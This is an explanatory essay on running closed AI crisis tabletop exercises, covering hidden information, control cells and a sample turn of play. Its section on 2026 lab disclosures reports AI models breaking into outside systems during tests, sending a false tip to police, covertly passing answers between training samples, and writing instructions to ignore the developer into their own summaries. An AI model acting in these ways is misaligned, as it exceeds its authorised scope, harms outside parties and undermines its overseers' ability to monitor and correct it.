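# Secret information, fog of war and control cells in AI crisis exercises

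## What does it mean to hide information in a crisis exercise?

A tabletop exercise is a discussion-based simulation in which people play roles and decide how to respond to events. The facilitator, who runs the exercise, describes an event, the players say what they would do, and the facilitator tells them what happens next. Armed forces have run exercises roughly like this for two centuries, usually calling them war games. Markley (2015), in *Strategic Wargaming Series Handbook*, describes the US Army War College's version as a structured, facilitated meeting of experts that should help with later strategic decisions.

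An AI crisis exercise simulates an event such as the theft of a powerful AI model, or the discovery that one has started to behave dangerously. Players act as governments, AI companies and the public. In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the race to build advanced AI, teams play states and technology firms. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting non-profit, runs an exercise in which someone also plays the AI.

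In a real crisis, no one would see the whole situation. A president would not know what a lab's engineers found last night, and the engineers would not know what the president's spies had reported. If everyone in an exercise hears everything, the players solve an easier problem than the real one, so some designers hide facts from them.

### Who sees what

*Fundamentals of War Gaming* (McHugh, 1966), a textbook for students at the US Naval War College, sorts games by how much the players know. In an open game, all players have complete information about each other's forces and plans. Most military games are closed, meaning that each player gets about as much information as a real person in that position would.

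A closed game needs a control cell (some organisers call it the white cell), a group of facilitators who keep track of the ground truth, meaning the actual state of the simulated world, and decide which parts of it each team learns. McHugh compared them to an "all-seeing, all-knowing, strictly impartial deity". The definition in the Naval War College's *War Gamers' Handbook*, a later guide for the college's own game staff, allows the information players receive to be distorted as well as incomplete. Each team uses what it receives to build a team picture, its own set of beliefs about what is going on.

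A closed game may be single-blind, meaning that only one side sees the other's true position. The effect is similar when the control cell plays the opponent, because the facilitators cannot forget what they know. In a double-blind game, no side sees the others' true position, and everything passes through the control cell. The term is unrelated to double-blind trials in medicine. The Naval War College uses the word "hybrid" for a game with both open and closed parts, such as one in which teams plan in separate rooms and then negotiate face to face.

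Suppose an AI lab stops its largest training run for two days. Only the control cell knows the full ground truth, which is that an employee copied the model's files to an outside server and plans to sell them to a criminal group. In a note, the control cell tells the lab team that an unknown party has copied the files and that security staff have halted training while they investigate. In a different note, it tells the team playing a rival government that satellite images show the lab's data centre went cold on Tuesday and warmed up again on Thursday.

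Both notes are entirely true, but both teams reach badly mistaken conclusions. The government team reasons that the lab has finished training its model and is about to release it, so it tells its own companies to hurry. The lab team, which already suspects a foreign government of the theft, sees the rival hurrying and concludes that it must be using the stolen files.

### From the Prussian map to the Pentagon

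Chess players can see all of each other's pieces and have to guess only at intentions. In the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, inventors expanded chess into military versions with infantry, artillery and terrain. In 1824 a Prussian artillery lieutenant, von Reisswitz, reworked a game of his father's into one that the army could use for training. It became known as Kriegsspiel, German for "war game", and it was designed to limit what players knew.

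By McHugh's account, the director of a Kriegsspiel gave both sides a written "general situation" and then gave each its own "special situation." The teams wrote orders, and the rules allowed for the time a messenger would need to deliver them. Only troops that the enemy could see went onto the map. The Australian Army's *Wargaming Handbook* (2022) adds that the umpire could keep a record of the hidden units and place them on the board when they came into view.

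McHugh lists this game as "open", although by his own definition it looks at least partly closed. He does not explain the label, but he may have been thinking of the single map that both sides shared. As this game shows, "open" and "closed" are two ends of a range, and a game can hide some information well while leaving other information visible.

Later designers separated the players physically. In 1876 General von Verdy du Vernois published a version with two rooms. One side stood at the umpire's map and explained its moves while the other studied its own map next door, and then they swapped. Before each side came in, the umpires covered or removed any enemy troops it had not yet found. Verdy also dropped the rules, the casualty tables and the dice, so one umpire both knew everything and decided everything. An early American game of shore batteries against ships had a simpler setup, with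 a curtain to hide the board and a bell that the director rang when it was the other side's turn to come in. The modern Kriegsspiel in the Australian Army's handbook has three tables, one for each side and one for the umpires.

The US Naval War College took up war gaming after a series of lectures in 1887 and made it part of the regular course in 1894. In many of the college's games, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command, the fleets started well out of sight of each other, so a player's first task was to find the enemy. When the college moved its game board onto the floor of a large room, the staff put up portable screens to limit each player's view to what he might have seen from his ship. The screens did not work for submarines, so submarine commanders moved to separate command centres and the staff kept an extra chart of what was happening underwater. In time that chart grew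 into a master plot of everything above, on and below the surface, which gave the control group a picture of the ground truth to work from.

Players in these games learned only afterwards what they had missed. The U.S. Naval Institute (1935) published an account of a naval game in which the contestants opened the "archives" after the fighting. Each could then see how well he had judged his enemy and how much he had not known about the enemy's movements. Most exercises now end with a debrief that serves the same purpose. The facilitators reveal the hidden facts, and the players review their decisions together.

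Between the world wars, war games began to include politics. German military-political games brought in politicians, businessmen and officials of the Propaganda Ministry. At Japan's Total War Research Institute, which opened in 1940, some players represented foreign powers and others represented the army, navy and civilian interests competing within Japan. The Japanese games are much closer to an AI exercise than a simulated tank battle is, because an AI lab and its own government may also want different things.

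After the war the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed political gaming as a method for studying foreign affairs. In *Some Observations on Political Gaming*, Goldhamer and Speier (1959) reviewed five years of this work in RAND's Social Science Division. They valued the games for teaching the players, testing a strategy before it was used in reality, and identifying questions that needed research. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a game using RAND's methods in 1960, with senior specialists from inside and outside government. In *On Free-Form Gaming*, Jones (1985) calls this type a "free-form game" and notes that studying political and military problems was its first use and remained its most common.

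The Pentagon also adopted the method, and McHugh describes its procedure. The organisers split the participants into a control group and two or more teams of five or six. Each team discussed strategies, consulted more senior officials who were available only briefly each day, and then gave the control group a written move. The control group weighed the opposing moves, updated the situation and sent intelligence back to the teams. The game lasted four to six days and ended with a critique. Besides handling ships over the horizon, the control group now had to work out what one government would learn of another's decisions, which is most of what a control cell does in a closed AI exercise.

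### Three things called fog of war

People use "fog of war" for almost anything a player does not know. The phrase covers at least three different situations, and a technique that suits one can spoil another.

A fact is hidden when somebody in the simulated world knows it and is keeping it from somebody else. In the example above, the lab knows about the theft and the rival government does not. The lab can confess, lie, trade the information for help, or say nothing and hope that no employee talks to a journalist. Because these are real decisions, a player has to hold the secret. The exercise therefore needs a separate briefing for each team, a private way to submit moves, and a procedure for deciding whether the other teams find out. Von Reisswitz's "special situation" was an early tool for this.

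Other facts are undiscovered, meaning that they are settled in the simulated world but no player knows them yet. For example, neither the lab nor the thief may have checked whether the stolen files are complete enough to run the model. No team has the answer to leak or lie about, so the players can only investigate. The control cell should therefore write down the answer before play starts, along with which tests would reveal it and how reliable they are, and then report the result to whoever spends the resources to run a test.

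The designer has not decided the remaining facts, and often could not have. For example, whether a third country bans the lab's products when it hears of the theft may depend on what the lab says in public, which the lab team has not yet chosen. For these facts the control cell needs adjudication, which means deciding the result of the players' actions by judgement, rules, dice or a mixture.

McHugh illustrates the methods with a submarine that fires a torpedo at a destroyer, with an 80 per cent chance of hitting. An umpire who works by judgement admires the captain's approach and rules a hit. An umpire who works by strict rules rolls for it and accepts the result, even if it is a miss. Under the mixed method, the director may overrule a miss, either because the captain did well or because sinking the destroyer would make a better game. Each method is a sensible way to decide an outcome that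 was open until the torpedo was fired, but not to tell a player about something that was already true.

Even professional guidance can fail to distinguish hidden information from information that does not exist yet. The Naval War College's handbook gives both weather and the international response to the players' actions as examples of information that only the umpires have. The umpires can know on the first morning that a storm is coming, but not how the world will respond to a move that nobody has made.

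A control cell that treats an undiscovered fact as an undecided one can give teams contradictory evidence. Suppose the facilitators think there is a 30 per cent chance that the stolen files work. They can roll once before play and write the answer down, or roll afresh each time a team runs a test. Either way, any single test has a 30 per cent chance of coming back positive. But if two teams test the same files separately, using a test that never errs, and the facilitators roll each time, there is a 42 per cent chance (2 × 0.3 × 0.7) that one team is told the files work and the other that they fail. The teams may then spend the next hour accusing each other of lying, when the facilitators accidentally caused the disagreement.

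Rolling once, at the first test, and keeping to the result would remove the contradiction, but the facilitator might still be tempted to choose whichever answer makes the exercise livelier or more agreeable. McHugh describes the Japanese navy's games in the spring of 1942, in which officers rehearsed the attack on Midway. An umpire, following the rules, found that American aircraft had scored nine hits and sunk two Japanese carriers. Rear Admiral Ugaki, who was directing the game, reduced this to three hits and one carrier sunk, and then let the sunken carrier take part in the next stage. Everyone who knew the umpire's count could see what he had done. If a facilitator changes a secret that nobody wrote down, there is no original record to compare it with.

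The opposite mistake is to treat an undecided matter as a secret. For example, a team sends spies to learn what the third country has decided about the ban, and the facilitator improvises a cabinet minute. This gives the country a policy and leaves the players much less to influence through later diplomacy. It would be better for the spies to report that the cabinet has not met.

A control cell can also hide a fact from the wrong people. If it never tells the lab team about the theft, the team cannot choose between disclosing it and staying silent, which was probably the most interesting choice in the exercise.

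The same fact in an AI exercise can be hidden, undiscovered or undecided. An AI model's disposition, for example, is what it is inclined to do, which may differ from how it behaves when people test it. If a player controls the AI and has a card stating its goals, the disposition is hidden. If the control cell has written the goals down but no player has seen them, it is undiscovered. If the facilitators plan to settle the question when it comes up, the disposition is undecided, and players can't learn anything about it by running tests before then.

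### Open or closed?

The simplest argument for an open game is that it can run in one room, with one map and a smaller control group. McHugh presents the choice as a trade in which the designer gives up realistic flows of information to save people, space and time. The players are then supposed to behave as if they knew only what their characters would know.

It is hard for players to act as if they don't know something. McHugh describes a Marine Corps game in which one player might act as a regimental commander, several battalion commanders and a number of company commanders all at once. If he knew something as a battalion commander that would take two hours to reach a platoon, he had to act as if he did not know it when playing the platoon commander. McHugh thought that this required imagination and mental discipline from the player, and careful monitoring by the control group. The Marine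 only had to ignore a fact until a set time had passed, but a player in an open AI exercise who has just heard the lab team discuss the theft has to work out what he would have made of a cold data centre if he had never heard about the theft, and then act on that guess with conviction. Good players will try, but it is hard to see how they or anyone else could tell whether they had succeeded.

Open games let players reason together, so for some purposes they are the better choice even when there is budget for a closed game. Markley reports that players at the Army War College learn from each other, and that most find the exchange of ideas professionally rewarding. The Australian Army's handbook describes a related form, the seminar game, in which a small group of experts debates a problem, normally a strategic one. If the aim is to draft an agreement under which labs would warn governments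 about stolen models, it helps if the person playing the lab can explain to everyone why a lab would keep quiet. A group that hears both sides of the cold data centre story can spot the misunderstanding and suggest a hotline faster than separated teams could.

A closed game tests whether people would use the hotline. Its players have to act before they understand the situation, choose which questions to ask, and decide whose word to trust. They can't get the answer from the other teams. A closed game also needs more rooms and more facilitators, and its players have to wait. According to McHugh's history of war gaming, the wait between moves, while the control group worked out results and passed on intelligence, caused more dissatisfaction than any other feature.

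Closing the game also gives the control cell a lot of influence over the outcome. In the example, the government team panicked over a satellite image. If its note had also said that police had visited the lab on Wednesday, the team might have guessed at a crime and waited. Both versions of the note are realistic. Anyone drawing a lesson from the panic therefore has to ask whether a real government would have had that information, as well as whether the players read the evidence sensibly.

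## What can governments, rival labs and the public not see?

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading American AI developers, published accounts of powerful models they had not released, break-ins their models had committed and safeguards that had failed. These accounts can help an exercise designer judge whether a real government would have heard about an event such as a police visit to an AI lab. Many give dates, so the designer can work out roughly how long a fact stayed inside the company. They cover only facts that eventually came out, so typical delays may be longer.

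### How capable are the unreleased models?

On 14 August Anthropic published a redacted version of its 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), which disclosed two successors to Claude Mythos 5, until then its strongest publicly known model. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), staff already "heavily used" the better one, Model 2, to write software and generate training data. The report described the company as of 15 July, so the public learned of Model 2 at least a month late. Attentive rivals had a clue two weeks before the report came out, when Anthropic mentioned that an unreleased model had carried out a break-in. Since many employees knew about Model 2, an exercise in which only the chief executive knows about the new model would be unrealistic, and it would leave out all the employees who might talk.

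Learning that a model exists is easier than learning what it can do. Anthropic judged in its Risk Report that its models had not yet doubled the pace of AI progress, though it was less confident of this than before. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, saw a private version of the report and much other unpublished data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low, but finds it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published this on 5 November, sixteen weeks after the date the report describes. Until then, a government that relied on public documents had only Anthropic's own judgement.

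Sometimes the lab does not know what its model can do either. On 7 August OpenAI said that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released (Constantin, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, 2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the same date for the internal finding, so the public heard of the suspicion almost at once. OpenAI confirmed the suspicion in *Path to Astra* on 1 September, after more tests. It defines a "Critical" model as one that can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

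For those 25 days, nobody had discovered Astra's true level. A designer can reproduce this by giving the lab team a card that reads "we cannot rule it out" and making the team use a turn on testing to find out. Deciding what to tell everyone in the meantime is the interesting part for the team.

### What has gone wrong inside the lab?

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into real computer systems three times during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

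Anthropic had found the three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, records of what a model did in each test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed some transcripts. Staff came across them in August while gathering material for METR and found a fourth break-in, from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged, and found nothing else as serious.

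The January break-in went undiscovered for about seven months, then stayed hidden for up to a few weeks until Anthropic published it on 9 September. The evidence was in the company's files the whole time. In an exercise, the lab team could have a record like this without having read it. The team would have to use a move to search for it, and the first search might miss something.

It is harder to tell how long OpenAI knew about its incidents before disclosing them. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe cases that the company made public on 16 September, the earliest of which dated from the previous October. In one, models used an internal software store as a message board to swap answers between training samples that were supposed to be separate. Fried and Sabin do not say when OpenAI first noticed each case. For most of the eleven months before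 it disclosed the earliest, the company may have been unaware of it or may have known and said nothing, and a control cell that borrows the case has to decide which.

Outsiders may learn the facts first. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on. In 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. The institute published a report on 4 August, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed on 23 October. The British government therefore had evidence about an American lab's model before the US government did, unless someone passed it on privately.

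In another case from July, a smaller Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police had only the message, which ended up marked as spam, and only Anthropic had the record of its model sending it. Fortune reported in October 2026 in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* that Anthropic took two months to detect and report the incident, a delay that the police called "unacceptable". A designer could give the message to one team and the record to another, and see whether they share what they have.

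Even a large, deliberate action can be hard to interpret from outside. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes the pause, came out on 18 November, seven weeks after it ended. The pause resembles the cold data centre in the earlier example, but satellite images might not have shown it because the company could have used the same chips for other work.

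News can travel within a lab in minutes. Under the rules that OpenAI described in August, its monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams about the most serious alerts. If they cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Executives are not among those listed to be paged, so a control cell can brief the player for the safety staff first and let that player decide when, and how bluntly, to tell executives.

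### How good are the safeguards?

Labs publish lists of their safeguards, but outsiders have more trouble learning how well those safeguards work. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security-minded commentary, highlights an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous content. When Anthropic discovered the gap, it revised its earlier assessment of the risk that its models would help someone make known chemical or biological weapons. For most of a year, the company's leaders had been as mistaken as the public, and someone probing the product for weaknesses might have found the gap before they did.

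Outside reviewers see more than the public does. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, was based on the company's internal version of the report. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Their best guess was still that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. Someone who read only the public version could reach the same conclusion without realising that it might not hold for the next, stronger model.

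An earlier review by METR (2026) also accepted a reassuring conclusion but rejected the argument for it. Anthropic's February report argued that there was very little risk of its models automating research and development with catastrophic results. Part of the evidence was a staff survey, whose summary counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed about the risk because of other evidence, including its own tests, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. An exercise could include a public document that reaches the right conclusion through a poor argument. Teams that check the argument may then distrust a lab that is telling the truth.

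Contracts determine what reviewers may say. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review or redacted any part of it, but redacted nothing. For the November review, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could reveal that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted parts. On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would examine its models and safeguards from inside, under rules that also cover publication and conflicts of interest.

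Earlier in the year, METR had assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. An exercise could include a player like METR, who has seen rival labs' secrets and can publish only on agreed terms. Other teams could then bargain for access or press for better terms, which is more interesting than asking the control cell for the truth.

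### What is the model disposed to do?

Nobody may know the model's disposition, since tests can mislead. But the lab has evidence about it, and can hide that evidence even if the disposition is undiscovered. In one of the OpenAI incidents, a model related to Astra inserted instructions into its own working summaries, including directions to ignore messages from the developer. OpenAI found 27 such summaries. Before OpenAI published the case, a government asking whether the model was safe would have depended on the company to mention them.

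The evidence can also look different depending on how much of it someone has. In the British test, 34 of the 43 runs contained no unsanctioned action. If each run is independent and carries the same risk, a tester who ran the test three times would have had about an even chance of seeing no unsanctioned action (0.79³ ≈ 0.49). Two teams with genuine results could therefore disagree about the same model.

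Governments may receive a lab's interpretation of an incident before they see the evidence. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces criticisms by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, including one about a letter from Anthropic to Congress. The letter blamed break-ins by Anthropic's models on the misconfiguration and said they were not best seen as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later retreated from this account, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the company could have handled the matter better. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor security, but also to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A control cell might give the government team the equivalent of the letter on turn 2 and the fuller account on turn 4, after the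 team has acted on the letter.

### Turning a delay into turns

Two American state laws limit how long a lab may stay silent about a critical safety incident. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large developers 15 days to report one. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and allows 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) from the trade news site The Paypers. The act applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the largest first fine is less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue, and some lab teams will decide to pay it rather than report.

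California's reporting deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident. Neither deadline would have required a report in January about the break-in that Anthropic found in August. California's reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from public-records requests, so the public may still hear nothing. Many embarrassing events will also fall below the legal threshold for reporting, probably including a false tip in a spam folder.

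For those, the public depends on voluntary promises. OpenAI has said it will publish straightforward cases within 6 business days and cases that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases take longer, and security or legal obligations can delay the details.

The control cell should write down when the incident happened, when the lab will notice it and how long the lab then has to report it. Suppose each turn represents a week, and on day 2 of turn 3 a lab notices an incident serious enough for both laws to cover. The 72-hour report is due on day 5, so the government learns of the incident in turn 3. If the lab had noticed on day 5, the report would have been due on the first day of turn 4, and the government would have learned then. Under the other law's 15-day deadline, a lab that noticed on day 2 of turn 3 would have until turn 5 to report, by which time the crisis may have moved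 on.

The length of a turn determines whether the law affects play. With three-month turns, both reports usually arrive in the same turn that the lab notices the problem, so the lab can hardly stay silent without breaking the law. If turns last one day, the 15-day report will probably arrive after the exercise has ended. In either case, the lab team should be able to report early, or miss the deadline and take the risk.

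### Will labs keep their best systems secret for longer?

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, guesses in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) that a new AI capability typically exists for three to nine months before the public hears of it. He expects the gap to grow as labs approach AGI, by which he means AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He thinks a lab's leaders will keep their progress secret because they fear a public backlash, competitors who race harder, and anyone with the power to shut them down. He also expects secrecy to become easier, because fewer people will know about the research once AI does it.

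Kokotajlo also predicts that the secret will be shared by a few dozen employees who check whether the system is trustworthy and a similarly small group of executives and White House officials who read their reports. He argues that the company will want to tell the president, because a president who already knows the secret will see a later whistleblower as a traitor. He thinks the most likely result is a misaligned system that this group believes is aligned. If the system is aligned, the same few people will hold unprecedented power.

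The 2026 cases give his guess limited support. The public heard of OpenAI's suspicion about Astra on the day the company reached it, and of Model 2 at least a month after staff began using it. It is unclear how long either capability had existed by then. These companies chose to disclose, and in OpenAI's case a serious incident had already drawn attention to its models. Neither case shows what a lab would do with a system it believed would put it far ahead. For an exercise set in ordinary times, one to three months seems a reasonable starting delay, provided the lab team can extend it.

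Security is a serious reason for some secrecy. If Anthropic had announced its classifier gap before closing it, anyone who wanted help with a weapon would have known where to look. Kokotajlo used to believe, more broadly, that openness would intensify the race and help whoever cut the most corners on safety to win. He now thinks that rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway, and that the Chinese government will find out whether or not the American public is told. He notes that the Manhattan Project kept the atomic bomb secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

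This reply works better for foreign states than for criminals, because a major intelligence service may well steal a lab's test results but a small terrorist group probably can't. Kokotajlo's proposal allows for this difference. Labs would keep their model files secure, but they would publish what their latest systems can do and why they think those systems are safe, and give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access. He accepts that some bad actors would learn some things sooner, and thinks the extra scrutiny is worth it.

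A commenter under the essay doubted that openness would spread power, arguing that if a company went public with its work, the government would take control of the project. That may be right, but the safety argument for openness mostly still holds, since ten thousand researchers could find a flaw that a few dozen employees had missed. In an exercise, publishing should both help and hurt a lab. The lab might get a free test result from outside researchers, but its rivals would learn how far ahead it is.

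### A starting sheet

The table below assumes an American lab in 2027 and one-month turns. Turn 0 is the turn in which the fact becomes true. The timings are estimates, based where possible on the 2026 cases, and a leak, a confession or a successful spy can reveal any of the facts sooner. "Home government" may need splitting, since a state office, the White House and Congress can each know different things.

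| Fact | Lab leadership | Lab safety staff | Home government | Rival lab | Foreign government | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An internal model is much stronger than any released one | Turn 0 | Turn 0 | When the lab briefs it, or with the public | Rumours from turn 1 | With the public, or earlier through spies | Turns 1–3, or up to turn 9 if the lab stays quiet |
| The model has reached a dangerous level of capability | Suspects at turn 0, knows at turn 1 | Suspects at turn 0, knows at turn 1 | When the lab tells it | With the public | With the public, or earlier through spies | Same turn as the lab, if the lab announces it |
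| The model has broken into an outside system | When safety staff tell them | Turns 0–7, depending on searches | Within 72 hours or 15 days of the lab noticing, if the law covers it | With the public | Turn 0, if its own testers saw it happen | Usually 0–2 turns after the lab notices |
| The lab has halted a training run | Turn 0 | Turn 0 | When the lab tells it | Rumours from turn 1 | May see less activity at turn 0, without the reason | Turns 0–2 |
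| A safeguard has a gap | When safety staff tell them | Up to turn 11 | When the lab tells it | With the public | Any turn in which its hackers find the gap | After the repair, if at all |
| Test records show troubling behaviour | When safety staff tell them | When someone reads the records | If it asks, or if the law covers it | With the public | With the public, or earlier through spies | Turns 1–11, usually as a summary |
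| What the model is really disposed to do | Unknown; has staff summaries | Unknown; has the test records | Unknown; has the lab's account | Unknown; has published reports | Unknown; has published reports and anything stolen | Unknown; has published reports |

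## How does a closed exercise run, turn by turn?

A starting sheet shows only what the teams know when play begins. From then on the players act, lie and spy on one another, and the control cell has to keep track of what is true and what each team has heard. Closed exercises usually do this by repeating the same steps every turn.

The best documented AI example is Intelligence Rising, a game about the race to build advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games that its three senior facilitators ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams play the governments of the United States and China and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn, every team chooses two policy actions, ranging from a new law to a naval blockade, and decides what AI research its staff will do. The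 teams commit to their choices before learning what the others chose. A team can keep its policy actions or its research secret, and the facilitator then works out the results privately.

*A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a set of slides for players, adds the rule that at least one of a team's two policy actions must be public. With four teams, the facilitator then has at most four secret policy actions to resolve in a round instead of eight. Teams also have to choose what to hide, because a team that hacks a rival and bribes its staff in the same round can keep only one of those actions secret.

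Some exercises have no such limits. *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* describes a test of The Endgame, an AI exercise for about 40 players. A team could simply declare that it was releasing a new model or launching a cyberattack, and the players were unsure how much the game master would allow. If secret actions worked this way, nothing would discourage a team from trying every one it could think of.

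### How Intelligence Rising got its rules

The game grew out of a role-play that Shahar Avin, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), tried in July 2017 with Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. According to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, Avin was inspired by a three-person session that "did not end well".

For the next two years the game had hardly any rules. Players chose their own roles and did whatever they had the time and imagination for. Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020), in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, describe a cycle of negotiation, private actions, public actions and an update on the state of the world. The facilitator decided what each action achieved, sometimes with the help of a random number generator, and either told the team directly or put the result in the next update. The game included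 secret actions from early on, but their results depended almost entirely on the facilitator's view of how the world works.

A design workshop in Oxford produced the first tabletop version in September 2019. The workshop settled on the four teams, gave each of them scores for military strength, influence, cyber power and budget, and introduced a technology tree, a chart showing which AI advances must come before others. One early version had eight players, two to a team, so a company had both a chief executive and an AI lab head. Players could pursue research in public or in private, and rolled one die for each unit of research staff they assigned to a project. Avin and his co-designers wanted to see what makes a team keep a project secret, and how other teams react when they suspect a secret project.

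CSER says the fixed rules made sessions more consistent and required less expertise from the facilitator. The rules still left room for judgement. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that facilitators differed somewhat in, for example, how they handled a government's attempt to nationalise a company and how they decided whether an advanced AI system was safe.

The pandemic then forced the game online, and the designers began testing an internet version in April 2020, mainly using Google Slides and the chat service Discord. They later added formal conditions for winning and losing. In-person games resumed in 2022, with players reading the game materials on laptops or phones. The charity Technology Strategy Roleplay now runs Intelligence Rising. According to SXSW London's *Decision-Making at the Edge* (2026), the charity was also due to help present Science 2030, a newer exercise about AI in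 science, in June 2026.

### The steps of a turn

Play starts with a private briefing for each team. Avin and colleagues wrote one sheet for each organisation and one for each character, and the facilitator met every player for 15 to 30 minutes before some of the early games. After that, the private report from each turn serves as the briefing for the next.

The teams plan separately and then negotiate. A lab might promise its government a pause in training, or two states might agree on a treaty, but nothing the teams say at this stage is binding. A facilitator should note who met whom and, if possible, what they said. Otherwise, if a lab informally mentions a theft to the government, the control cell's record of what the government knows will be out of date.

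Each team then writes its orders and hands them in before any team reveals anything. This step is easy to get wrong. *AGI development role playing game*, a player's write-up, describes a version of Intelligence Rising in which the groups have 20 minutes to negotiate and send the organisers up to one private action. They then have 10 minutes to present up to two public actions to everyone. Unless the groups have written down their public actions first, whoever speaks last can change plans after hearing the others.

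The Naval War College calls its order form a move sheet. Teams use it to record what they are doing, why, and what they hope will happen. The reasons are especially useful for secret orders, because a facilitator can't ask about them aloud without giving the secret away.

A form for an AI exercise could also have separate lines for what a team says and what it does. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) reports 21 games in which AI models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both sides simultaneously chose a public signal and a private action, and a side's signal did not have to match its action. Separate lines make the facilitator less likely to assume that a team has paused just because it announced a pause.

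The control cell now resolves all the orders together. In Intelligence Rising, the facilitator rolls several six-sided dice for an action, and a 5 or a 6 is a success. Facilitators should set a rule before play for the sequence in which orders take effect, because if one team weakens a defence in the same turn that another attacks it, the attack's odds depend on which happens first.

Secret orders need closed adjudication, in which the facilitators decide the results among themselves, out of the players' sight. In what the Naval War College calls open adjudication, the two sides work out the results together in a guided discussion. That may suit a trade deal, but it would reveal an intrusion to the other side.

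The control cell enters each result in the master record, its running account of the ground truth, before telling any team, so that its reports stay consistent. The entry should include the dice rolls and which teams know the result.

Finally, each team gets a private report and everyone gets a public one. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Definitions* lists a player's own forces, friends or allies, and surveillance systems among the possible sources of his information. This suggests that the facilitators should be able to name the employee, ally or satellite that supplied the information in each sentence of a private report.

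Facilitators should attribute public reports to a source, because players tend to believe whatever a facilitator tells them. They may take "the lab has paused training" as a ruling, but "the lab says it has paused training" lets them judge whether it is true. The closing update of an early game in Cambridge used this kind of attribution. It reported that sources had confirmed to the *New York Times* that someone had built AGI, but that their confidence that it was safe ranged from 25 to 75 per cent.

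A game of Intelligence Rising has four to six rounds of about 30 minutes each. The alternative to turns is a running clock, on which half an hour of play might represent a day and teams send in orders whenever they like. This is probably closer to how a crisis feels, but teams work at different speeds, and the Naval War College warns that facilitators may have to stop the game periodically to bring them back to the same point. Turns are safer when many secret actions are in progress at once.

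### A false pause

The turn below borrows the four teams, two policy actions and dice of Intelligence Rising. A round of that game represents two years, but this turn lasts one month because a lab could hardly fake a pause for two years. The lab needs five successes in total to finish a training run. An intruder gets in by rolling more successes than the defender. The two governments do too little research of their own for it to matter here.

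During the negotiation, the American lab tells its government that it will stop training for a month so that its safety staff can catch up. The government believes this and promises to praise the decision in public. It also decides that a lab that isn't training needs less protection. Meanwhile, the Chinese government plans an intrusion without telling the Chinese company.

After resolving the orders, the control cell has this master record for turn 3:

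| Order or check | Secret? | Dice | What is now true | Who knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American government moves the team guarding the lab's network to the power grid | Yes | None | The lab defends itself with two dice instead of three | American government |
| American lab announces a one-month pause in training | No | None | The announcement is false | All teams heard it; only the lab knows it is false |
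| American lab tells only 40 employees that training continues | Yes | None | The rest of the staff believe in the pause | American lab |
| American lab puts all six research units on training | Yes | 2 successes from 6 dice | The run has four of the five successes it needs | American lab |
| Chinese government breaks into the lab's network to see what it is training | Yes | 2 successes against 1 | It has copied a week of electricity records | Chinese government |
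| Control cell checks whether the lab notices | Yes | A 5 on one die | Security staff have found a strange login but cannot trace it | American lab |
| American government praises the pause and asks China to match it | No | None | As announced | All teams |
| Chinese government proposes talks on AI safety | No | None | As announced | All teams |
| Chinese company cuts its prices | No | None | As announced | All teams |
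| Chinese company advertises jobs for American researchers | No | None | Two of the lab's engineers have applied, neither of whom knows about the secret run | All teams saw the advertisement; only the company knows who applied |
| Chinese company puts four research units on a coding product | No | 1 success from 4 dice | The product is on sale | All teams |

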